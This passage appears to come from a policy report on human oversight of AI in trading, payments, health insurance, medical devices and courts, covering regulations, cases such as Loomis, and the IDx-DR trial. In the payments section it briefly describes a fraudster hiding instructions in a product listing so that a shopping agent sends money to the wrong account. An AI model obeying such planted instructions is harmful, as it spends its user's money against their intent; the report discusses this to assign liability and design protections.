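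In Baum and Laux's terms, the firm has gates around the algorithm, limits set in advance, and a switch during trading. The switch is probably the weakest. Five seconds is a long time for trading software, and cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse trades that have already gone through. Most of the protection therefore depends on how well someone chose the limits, and neither rule sets numbers for them. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 suffered costly trading failures while such rules were in force.

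### Named managers and reasonable steps

Under the British Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) for banks and insurers, must approve the person before they take up the role. The regime has no separate post for AI, so responsibility for a credit model or trading algorithm falls to the senior manager who runs the business or technology concerned.

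To penalise a manager under the regime's duty of responsibility, the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which it did so, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The regulator judges those steps by what the manager knew or should have known at the time.

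The TSB case shows how the requirement to take reasonable steps applies to technology bought from a supplier. In 2018 the bank moved customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB adequately supervised the supplier, whose assurances that it was ready needed more scrutiny. No AI was involved, but a manager who accepts a vendor's word that its credit model is fair could face similar criticism.

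The reasonable-steps test is harder to apply to AI when no single manager can see the whole system. Anderson (2026), in *Cultures Reshaped By Automation*, points out that technology, operations, risk and compliance departments each tend to hold only part of the knowledge and data. People who are remote from the AI's decisions are also less likely to feel that the results are theirs, and so less likely to object when something seems wrong. The test gives the named manager a reason to gather the scattered knowledge. But if everyone took reasonable steps and the system still does harm, no individual is at fault, though the firm is still answerable to the regulator.

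### What regulators say about AI agents

The rules described so far apply whatever technology a bank or broker uses, so they already cover AI agents. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called in June 2026 for tighter controls on agents because their risks can "materialise at great speed" (quoted in *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, The Business Times, 2026). National regulators have mostly responded with guidance.

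| Regulator | Latest text | Status | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (US) | Observations on AI agents, January 2026 | No new rule | Firms should consider where agents need a human in the loop |
| Bank of England | Speech by a deputy governor, June 2026 | No new rule | Approval of every action is unrealistic |
| Reserve Bank of India | Guidance on model risk, June 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 24 July | Override and kill switch; the board is responsible |
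| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk, October 2026 | Final; phased in from October 2027 to October 2028 | Board and senior management must oversee AI risk |
| FCA (UK) | Expectations for agentic AI, November 2026 | Guidance on existing duties; a framework for agents is planned | The firm and its senior managers stay responsible |

FINRA has been the most tentative. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents that analyse markets, devise strategies and execute trades with varying levels of human oversight. FINRA's regulatory guidance, *GenAI*, suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, track its actions and restrict what it can do. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* noted that there were no formal rule changes yet. An American broker whose agent sends orders to an exchange must still put them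 through the Rule 15c3-5 checks.

*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech given on 29 June by Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden, discusses what AI means for financial stability. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic", and that firms may need "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks". No single firm's kill switch could limit or stop trading across a whole market. According to Burges Salmon, Breeden raised the possibility of such market-wide measures if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

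India's proposal is the most specific about controls. The Reserve Bank's draft would make a lender's board responsible for AI-driven decisions. It would also have lenders build "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements" into their AI models, as ThePrint reported. A bank that switches off its credit model still has applicants waiting and needs officers who can assess them by hand, whereas a trading firm can cancel its orders and stay out of the market for the afternoon. The RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) covers business continuity and says that further requirements for AI models may follow.

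Singapore has finalised its guidelines on AI risk management but has given firms a long time to comply. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, including for AI from third parties. The guidelines also cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The oversight and risk management expectations apply from 7 October 2027, and the controls over a system's life cycle apply a year later. The draft included human oversight of individual systems in the life-cycle controls. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance, so the expectations firms are preparing for may soon change.

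The FCA's latest statement, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, applies the Senior Managers regime to agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it. The firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks this creates and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. This makes the reasonable-steps test somewhat more concrete, since a manager who cannot say what an agent can do would have difficulty defending its use. The FCA also plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

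### Who authorised the agent's payment

When a customer uses an agent to shop, the customer sets the spending limits, rather than someone at the bank. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to £100 a month. The customer has approved a mandate, a general authority to spend within that budget, without seeing any of the purchases.

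British payment law leaves some room for AI agents to make payments without the payer approving each one. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. But the payer must give that consent in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider, so an instruction typed into a shopping agent may not qualify if the bank never agreed to accept it.

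The distinction matters because the provider generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment and must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 if someone used a lost or stolen card or security details. A customer who acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with those details bears the whole loss. If the customer and provider disagree, the provider cannot win merely by showing that someone used the right credentials.

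Three mishaps with the £100 budget would raise different problems. If the agent spends £80 on the wrong groceries, the payment is probably authorised, and the customer must seek a remedy from the shop or the agent's supplier. If it spends £140, the customer can say they never consented to that payment. That argument is strong if the bank had agreed to enforce the limit, but weaker if the limit existed only in the agent's settings and the bank received what looked like a valid order. If a fraudster hides instructions in a product listing and the agent sends £60 to the wrong account, the payment is within budget, but the customer did not intend to pay the fraudster. Britain's reimbursement scheme for bank transfers was written for people deceived by fraudsters, and Pinsent Masons expects regulators will need to extend it to manipulated agents.

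Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could split authorisation into two stages. They would first ask whether the customer gave the agent authority and on what terms, and then whether each payment fell within those terms. If a payment did not, the organisation deploying the agent might bear some responsibility. This division seems sensible because the customer controls the terms but has little control over how the agent follows them. The customer would still bear the £80 loss from the wrong groceries.

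Existing security checks make the mandate harder to use. For many electronic payments, the provider must verify at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint, which an agent does not have. For remote payments, the provider must also tie the check to a specific amount and payee, and a customer who tells an agent to find the cheapest printer does not yet know either. One proposed solution is a digital token that the customer issues to the agent, with an expiry date and a limit on what the agent may buy.

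Customers can get around all this by giving the agent their bank login, but doing so is risky. American rules on electronic transfers generally do not treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it. It is unsettled whether software can be a "person" under these rules. In Singapore, the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers in November not to hand over their login details. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that Chia also asked, without answering, who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions.

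MAS is starting with the information problem. Its planned "know your agent" protocol would let a bank check who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority it has and how reliable it is. The bank could then compare the £140 purchase with the £100 budget and refuse it, much as a broker's software blocks an order above a credit limit. Until something like this exists, British providers have to decide for themselves whether to accept payments instructed by an agent. Albu reports that the FCA has asked them to consider this question and what liabilities they would take on if they accepted.

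## Rules for diagnosis, treatment and insurance coverage

A patient with chronic back pain may depend on one program to read the spinal scan, another to suggest an injection or a referral to a surgeon, and a third to check whether the insurer should pay. In the United States, federal device law covers most diagnostic software, state law largely determines who may prescribe or give therapy, and insurance rules determine who may refuse to pay. Of the three, the insurance rules most firmly require human involvement.

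### Who may refuse to pay

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The doctor sends a request with clinical notes, and the insurer checks whether the policy covers the treatment and whether the patient needs it, which insurers call medical necessity.

Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

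The law mostly restricts refusals. An insurer's ordinary staff may approve a request, but only a clinician may deny or modify one. Software can probably still approve a straightforward injection without human review. Under a sentence added in 2024, only a clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity", which read literally would include approvals, but the sentence refers back to the provision on denials. The ban on delay is harder to apply. If software approves nine requests immediately and sends the tenth to a clinician's queue, it has arguably delayed the tenth. The law limits that wait to five business days after the insurer has the information it needs, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health.

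SB 1120 also keeps the requirement that an insurer's letter to the treating doctor name the professional responsible for a denial and give a direct telephone number. An American lender, by contrast, must give a refused borrower reasons but does not have to name who made the decision. The insurer must periodically review how well its software performs, but SB 1120 does not require it to measure how often its clinicians catch the software's mistakes. The law also sets no minimum time for reading a file, although patients have sued insurers over denials that doctors allegedly signed in seconds.

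Later state laws differ in how much a clinician may rely on the software. Nebraska forbids insurers only from using AI as the sole basis for denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial personally and exercise independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", so a clinician there who mainly follows the software's recommendation may be breaking the law. None of these laws covers everyone with insurance, because federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

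### Medicare's two versions

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has its own rules. About half of its members choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage. Since 2024 these insurers have had to judge medical necessity by each patient's circumstances. They may use an algorithm to assist, but they cannot justify a denial by what similar patients usually need. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it, and a different physician must decide any appeal. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) describes SB 1120 as consistent with this federal guidance.

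Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, seldom required prior authorisation until January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, then started a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to review requests for a short list of procedures that CMS considers prone to waste, including steroid injections for back pain. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, and CMS aims to automate approvals wherever possible.

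A patient whose request is refused cannot appeal immediately, because the right of appeal applies only to claims. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. To appeal, the patient must first have the injection, after a written warning that Medicare may not pay, and then wait for Medicare to deny the claim, so anyone who cannot risk the bill cannot appeal.

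| Rules | Approval | Denial | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Software probably may approve | A licensed clinician competent in the issue | Left to other state law |
| Medicare Advantage | No person required | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise | A physician who took no part in the denial |
| WISeR | No person required | A licensed clinician with relevant expertise | A person who took no part in the first decision, once Medicare has denied a claim |

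The companies earn a percentage of the savings that CMS attributes to their reviews, so the clinician who must check each refusal works for a business that makes money from refusals. The EDPS had this kind of pressure in mind when it listed intention among its conditions for oversight. CMS tries to offset the pressure by auditing decisions, cutting the pay of inaccurate companies and withholding payment when a patient wins on appeal. These measures should help, but they depend on audits and on patients appealing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

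The pilot began badly. Hanson describes letters from the first three months in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three. Arizona's had sent no decision letters at all. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients complained of red tape. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes reports of harm to patients in records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government.

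It is unclear how much AI or the clinicians contributed to this. The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed a rushed start, and Arizona's contractor said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Congress may end the pilot anyway. A House committee voted in June to bar federal money for it, and the temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December.

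### Software whose reasoning a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software must meet four conditions to escape regulation as a device:

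- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results, a radiologist's written report or published guidelines.
- It supports a healthcare professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

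A program that uses the notes of the patient with chronic back pain to recommend only one option, either conservative treatment or a referral to a surgeon, would normally fail the third condition. Under the new guidance, the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The program remains a device if it also reads the scan, or if the patient has just been in a car crash and may need treatment at once.

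The distinction between chronic and urgent cases comes from the FDA's view of automation bias. A clinician with little time to consider other information is more likely to follow bad advice, or to miss something because the software did not prompt them. The agency so assumes that nobody can independently review a recommendation for a critical, urgent decision. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, so developers have to guess whether two hours is enough time for independent review.

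Human involvement does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class, but in the United States, software can be exempt from device regulation altogether if doctors are able to check its reasoning. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's data and validation in plain language and point out missing inputs, and says that some may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. Because the exemption depends on what the software allows doctors to do, it still applies if they accept every recommendation without reading any of this information, and the FDA may never have examined the software's accuracy.

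Software that reads scans gets no such exemption, even if a radiologist checks every result. But FDA authorisation is weak evidence that a device improves patient outcomes. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 authorised AI devices, 34 had a registered prospective trial. Just three had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

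### A diagnosis without a doctor

US medical device law does not require a doctor to take part in a diagnosis. A company can ask the FDA to authorise software that works alone if it has evidence that the software is safe and effective for that use. The FDA first authorised such software in April 2018. The product, IDx-DR (later renamed LumineticsCore), checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness.

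A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs both of the patient's eyes. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software then returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months. It does not choose a treatment. No clinician has to interpret the photographs, and if they are too poor, the software prompts staff to retake them. The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the software to one camera model and to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Under the summary, physicians should also review the result and advise the patient on any referral.

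Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's result. For the 819 patients with usable results from both, the comparison looked like this:

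| Software's result | More than mild disease | No or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Screen again in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |

The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (87.4% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5% specificity). The researchers had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, and correcting for this changed the figures to 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% discussed with the FDA beforehand. The range of uncertainty for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. In the worst case, where the software was wrong about all 40 patients whose reference images could not be graded, sensitivity fell to 80.7%.

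A specialist would examine the 238 referred patients and soon discover the 65 false alarms. Nobody would re-examine the 581 others, so the 25 whose disease the software missed might wait a year. The severity of the missed cases therefore matters, and the software did better on severe disease, catching all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. It was not designed to look for other eye diseases, and it did not refer six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma that a specialist looking at the same eye might have noticed.

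The prior authorisation rules also require human review of only one of the two possible decisions. A clinician must check refusals but not approvals, and a wrong automatic approval mainly costs the insurer money. With IDx-DR, no clinician checks negative results, and a wrong one can harm the patient.

IDx, the manufacturer, accepted liability for its system by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls "innovative but exceptional". It also carried malpractice insurance, as *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* noted in 2019. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* summarises the general division of liability that Abràmoff, the company's founder, has argued for. The creator would answer for harm from autonomous AI used as authorised, and the clinic would be responsible for using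 it properly. With assistive AI, whose output a clinician can evaluate independently, the clinician would stay liable. The American Medical Association likewise recommends that developers of autonomous systems accept liability and insure against it. Holding the developer liable seems fairer than blaming a nurse who took the image, but the FDA did not make this a condition of authorisation, and another manufacturer could offer worse terms.

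The FDA has since authorised other systems for the same disease, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* gives a sensitivity of about 93% and a specificity of about 91% for the latter system, in a study of 531 people. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients, though most of the paper's authors work for the manufacturer.

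In Europe, autonomous AI tools are now approved for radiology too. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned et al., 2023) describes ChestLink, which can report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company Vara obtained certification in September 2026 to do the same for normal breast screening scans in 32 European countries. Both tools leave abnormal scans to a radiologist.

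### Prescriptions and therapy

Rules for treatment are based on the professional's licence. American federal law requires a prescription from a state-licensed practitioner, and software has no licence. Utah has tried to get around this with a regulatory sandbox, in which its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company that agrees to conditions.

In January 2026 Utah announced that a system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, ADHD drugs and injections. The system can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed. It questions the patient, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or, in uncertain cases, refers the patient to a physician. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance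 that covers the system's decisions.

Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone in that class. After that, the arrangement relies on the list of permitted drugs and the system's ability to detect when it is uncertain. Checking 250 renewals would reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the system made a dangerous mistake in one of every 100 renewals on average, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be about 8%. At one in 1,000, it would be about 78%. Both figures assume that physicians recognise every mistake.

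At the launch, Doctronic said its treatment plans had matched those of human doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This is only weak evidence for the pilot, because urgent care patients arrive with a new complaint, while the danger in a renewal is that the patient does not mention a change since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys.

A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go beyond prescription renewals and let AI qualify as a prescribing practitioner. The AI would qualify only if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it for prescribing.

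States have been more restrictive about therapy. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic conversations with clients. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative work and to draft treatment plans, which they must review and approve before using. Nevada limits AI in mental healthcare to administrative support and forbids companies from claiming that their software can provide such care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies do with users' data. Illinois's distinction between plans and conversations makes some sense, because a therapist can correct a plan before the client sees it but cannot approve each sentence of a live conversation in time.

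### The European timetable

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic software falls into this group. The oversight duties for this group and the other products in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, the main safeguards are those of EU device law, under which ChestLink reached the market. Even after that date, Article 14 will not oblige a radiologist to read every normal X-ray that ChestLink reports.

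The oversight duty applies to two medical uses eight months earlier, on 2 December 2027, because Annex III lists them separately. One is sorting emergency patients by urgency. The other is deciding for a public authority who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, so some European coverage decisions fall under the duty. The date for devices may matter less than it seems, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, would not apply directly.

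### For and against requiring a clinician

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, argued in a statement published by the California State Senate that an algorithm lacks full information about a patient's history and needs. This is a good reason to require a clinician if the clinician will find the missing facts. A reviewer who telephones the treating doctor may learn that the patient cannot tolerate the cheaper drug, but one who sees only the same form as the software probably will not. Requiring a clinician also lets the patient's doctor argue with a person who could lose their licence over a bad decision.

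The main objection to requiring human review is that patients have to wait for the clinician. This objection is weaker against laws like SB 1120 than against a general duty of human approval, because approvals can still be automatic. Patients who are denied do wait, but an instant refusal would hardly leave them better off. The objection is much stronger for screening. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. Requiring a specialist to read every photograph would bring back part of the shortage that autonomous screening is meant to relieve.

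A clinician may also be less accurate than the software. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the reference standard identified. Those studies involved different patients from the IDx-DR trial, so the results can't be compared directly, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a specialist's review improves accuracy. In controlled experiments, some doctors have also overruled correct software. Others may stop checking it for legal reasons. Saenz and colleagues expect courts to favour physicians who follow a rigorously validated autonomous system, which would make agreeing with it legally safer for the doctor even when the patient looks like an exception.

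## Rules for judges, sentencing and arbitration

A bank can choose who decides on its loans, but a judgment has no force unless it comes from someone the law has appointed to give it. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal "established by law". The judge has to hear both sides and normally has to give reasons, so that the loser can understand the result and appeal. An insurer may have broken a rule about review if its clinician signs a refusal without reading the file, but when a judge signs a judgment that way, the parties have not had a hearing.

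Judges also change the law. France's upper house, the Sénat, gives the example of Paul Magnaud, a judge who in 1898 read the penal code creatively to acquit a young mother of stealing bread for a child who had not eaten for more than a day. Software that picks the most probable ruling based on past cases would presumably have convicted her. This matters less in routine disputes over severance pay or child maintenance, where people mostly want the usual answer. France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, told the Sénat that predicting outcomes in such cases could encourage settlements.

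### France's rule of 1978

France restricted automated judging in 1978, long before courts had software capable of it. Its data protection law of 6 January provided that no court decision assessing human behaviour could be based on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions of the same kind could not be based *solely* on such processing. CNIL's *Loi n° 78-17 du 6 janvier 1978* (1978), the French data regulator's copy of the law as amended to 2011, keeps this distinction, as does Article 47 of the current text.

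The French rule for courts is much stricter than Article 22 GDPR because it omits the word "sole". A bank can avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer take a real part in the decision. But a French judge assessing someone's conduct may not base the decision even partly on an automated personality profile, however carefully the judge reads the rest of the file. Article 47 lets contracts, consent and administrative law justify some fully automated decisions, but these exceptions apply to the general rule, not to the sentence about assessing conduct in court. Some administrative judges still feared that the exceptions might be applied in court cases. The Sénat thought the consensus against automated judgments was strong enough to make a clarification unnecessary.

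The ban doesn't cover software that finds precedents, transcribes hearings or estimates the usual compensation for a broken leg. The French government tried to estimate compensation with DataJust, which extracted the sums parties claimed and courts awarded for bodily injuries. It abandoned the experiment in January 2022, after critics warned of dehumanised and uniform justice and the technical work proved difficult. The Cour de cassation has since listed its own needs for AI, which don't include help with decisions, according to Vie publique's *IA et justice* (2025).

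Another French rule makes it a crime to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, compare or predict their professional practices. It protects judges from litigants who want to target them. It could also deter researchers from finding out which judges always follow software recommendations.

### The COMPAS score in Wisconsin

American courts have been more willing to admit personality and risk profiles. The leading ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for the sentencing judge included an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial program from Northpointe.

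COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The scores compare the defendant with people with similar histories, and do not give the probability that this particular person will reoffend. Someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

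Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis argued that he could not check a secret formula, that a group statistic could not support an individual sentence, and that the program should not take his gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He could check the 21 answers about his criminal history in the report and argue that the scores were wrong, and the justices thought that including gender made the scores more accurate. They allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison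 or how severe the sentence is, and the scores cannot be the deciding factor in whether community supervision is safe. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

Any background report containing COMPAS scores must now warn the judge that:

- Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
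- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, no study had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected these warnings to change as new research appeared. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the warnings are unlikely to make judges much more sceptical because they do not indicate how strong the criticisms are. A judge told that "some studies" raise questions would still have to guess how much to discount a score of eight.

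The limits are also hard to apply. In a borderline case, finding that community supervision would be unsafe often amounts to choosing prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a concurrence, writing that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. After Loomis challenged his sentence, the sentencing judge said it would have been exactly the same without the scores, which would mean they contributed nothing to the decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this statement, although nobody can test it.

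Wisconsin's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the program misses. The ruling sets no such figure for judges, but studies of risk scores in pretrial hearings give some idea of how often judges depart from them.

### Judges as overseers under the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk category covers software that helps judges research and apply the law, but not tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments. Recital 61 states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own, and no article of the Act expressly bans automated judgments. The binding limits come from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, Article 22 GDPR and national laws such as France's.

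Once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, a court that uses a high-risk AI system will need a fundamental rights impact assessment, as the Council of Europe notes, and people to oversee the system. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) examines whether the judges who use these systems have the professional duties, skills, motivations and biases to suit them to oversight. It concludes that the task is too big for these judges alone, even though they already review each output and decide whether to follow it, and proposes involving judges in another way.

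Overseeing an AI program might be too big a task for one judge. Suppose a program summarises housing disputes and tends to leave out arguments by tenants who have no lawyer. A judge who reads one tenant's file may notice an omission and correct it. But to notice the pattern, someone has to compare hundreds of files from many judges and understand how the program works, and knowing the law of evidence does not help much with this.

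Judicial independence makes it harder to assign oversight to someone other than the judge. *AI and Judicial Independence* (Popotas, 2026) describes independence as freedom from outside pressure, including pressure from other judges. In a bank, a more senior overseer can correct the loan officer. But if a court president or justice ministry tracks how often each judge departs from the software, a judge who departs often may worry about promotion. The Act's duty to monitor the system does not require ranking judges. A court could have technical staff audit the program's summaries without recording who used them, and let a committee of judges decide whether to suspend the program. Each judge would remain free to ignore any output in the case at hand.

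### What Virginia, China, Brazil and Colombia require

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), which governs AI in criminal justice, took effect on 1 July 2025. It covers decisions from pretrial detention through prosecution and sentencing to parole. The judge or other official responsible must make each decision, and none may go ahead "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The law's definition of an AI-based tool is broad enough to include COMPAS. Defendants may challenge a tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits.

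The statute does not define involvement. The version that first passed the House of Delegates would have barred AI output from being the "sole basis" of a decision (VPAP, 2025), but the final text omits those words. A judge who adopts a recommendation with little thought has therefore arguably still made the decision. Another Virginia draft would have officials record the recommendation and their reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. The section in force in June 2026, Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), does not require this. Such a record would give an appeal court something to examine, though it would not prove that the judge thought independently.

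A December 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from replacing a judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results serve only as a reference, the judge remains responsible, and users may stop using AI at any time. Chinese courts nevertheless use AI for much of their work. The Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary on John Tasioulas* describes a platform that prepares an analysis for the judge and drafts a judgment, which the judge reviews and signs. According to a report from April 2025, the platform had been used in more than 15,000 cases and had raised efficiency by nearly 40%. This use complies with the opinion if the judge really decides, but a judge whose court expects that gain has less time to rethink a draft.

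Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the courts, adopted a similar rule in March 2025 with Resolution 615. Judges may use generative AI as an aid but not as an autonomous decision-maker, and they are fully responsible for the content of their decisions. The council had investigated a federal judge in 2023 over a ruling that cited precedents invented by ChatGPT.

Colombia's rules came out of a 2023 case in which a judge in Cartagena ruled that an autistic child's health insurer had to cover treatment without charging certain fees, and included answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. In ruling T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had worked out the decision and its reasons before consulting ChatGPT. It also told the body that runs the judiciary to write guidelines, which followed in December 2024. As in Loomis's case, the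 decision stood because the software had supposedly not affected it. Neither court said much about a judge who admits that the software was persuasive.

### Orders that cited invented cases

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case contained made-up quotations. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes named people who were not parties to the case. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges said that an intern had used ChatGPT for the first ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the second. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

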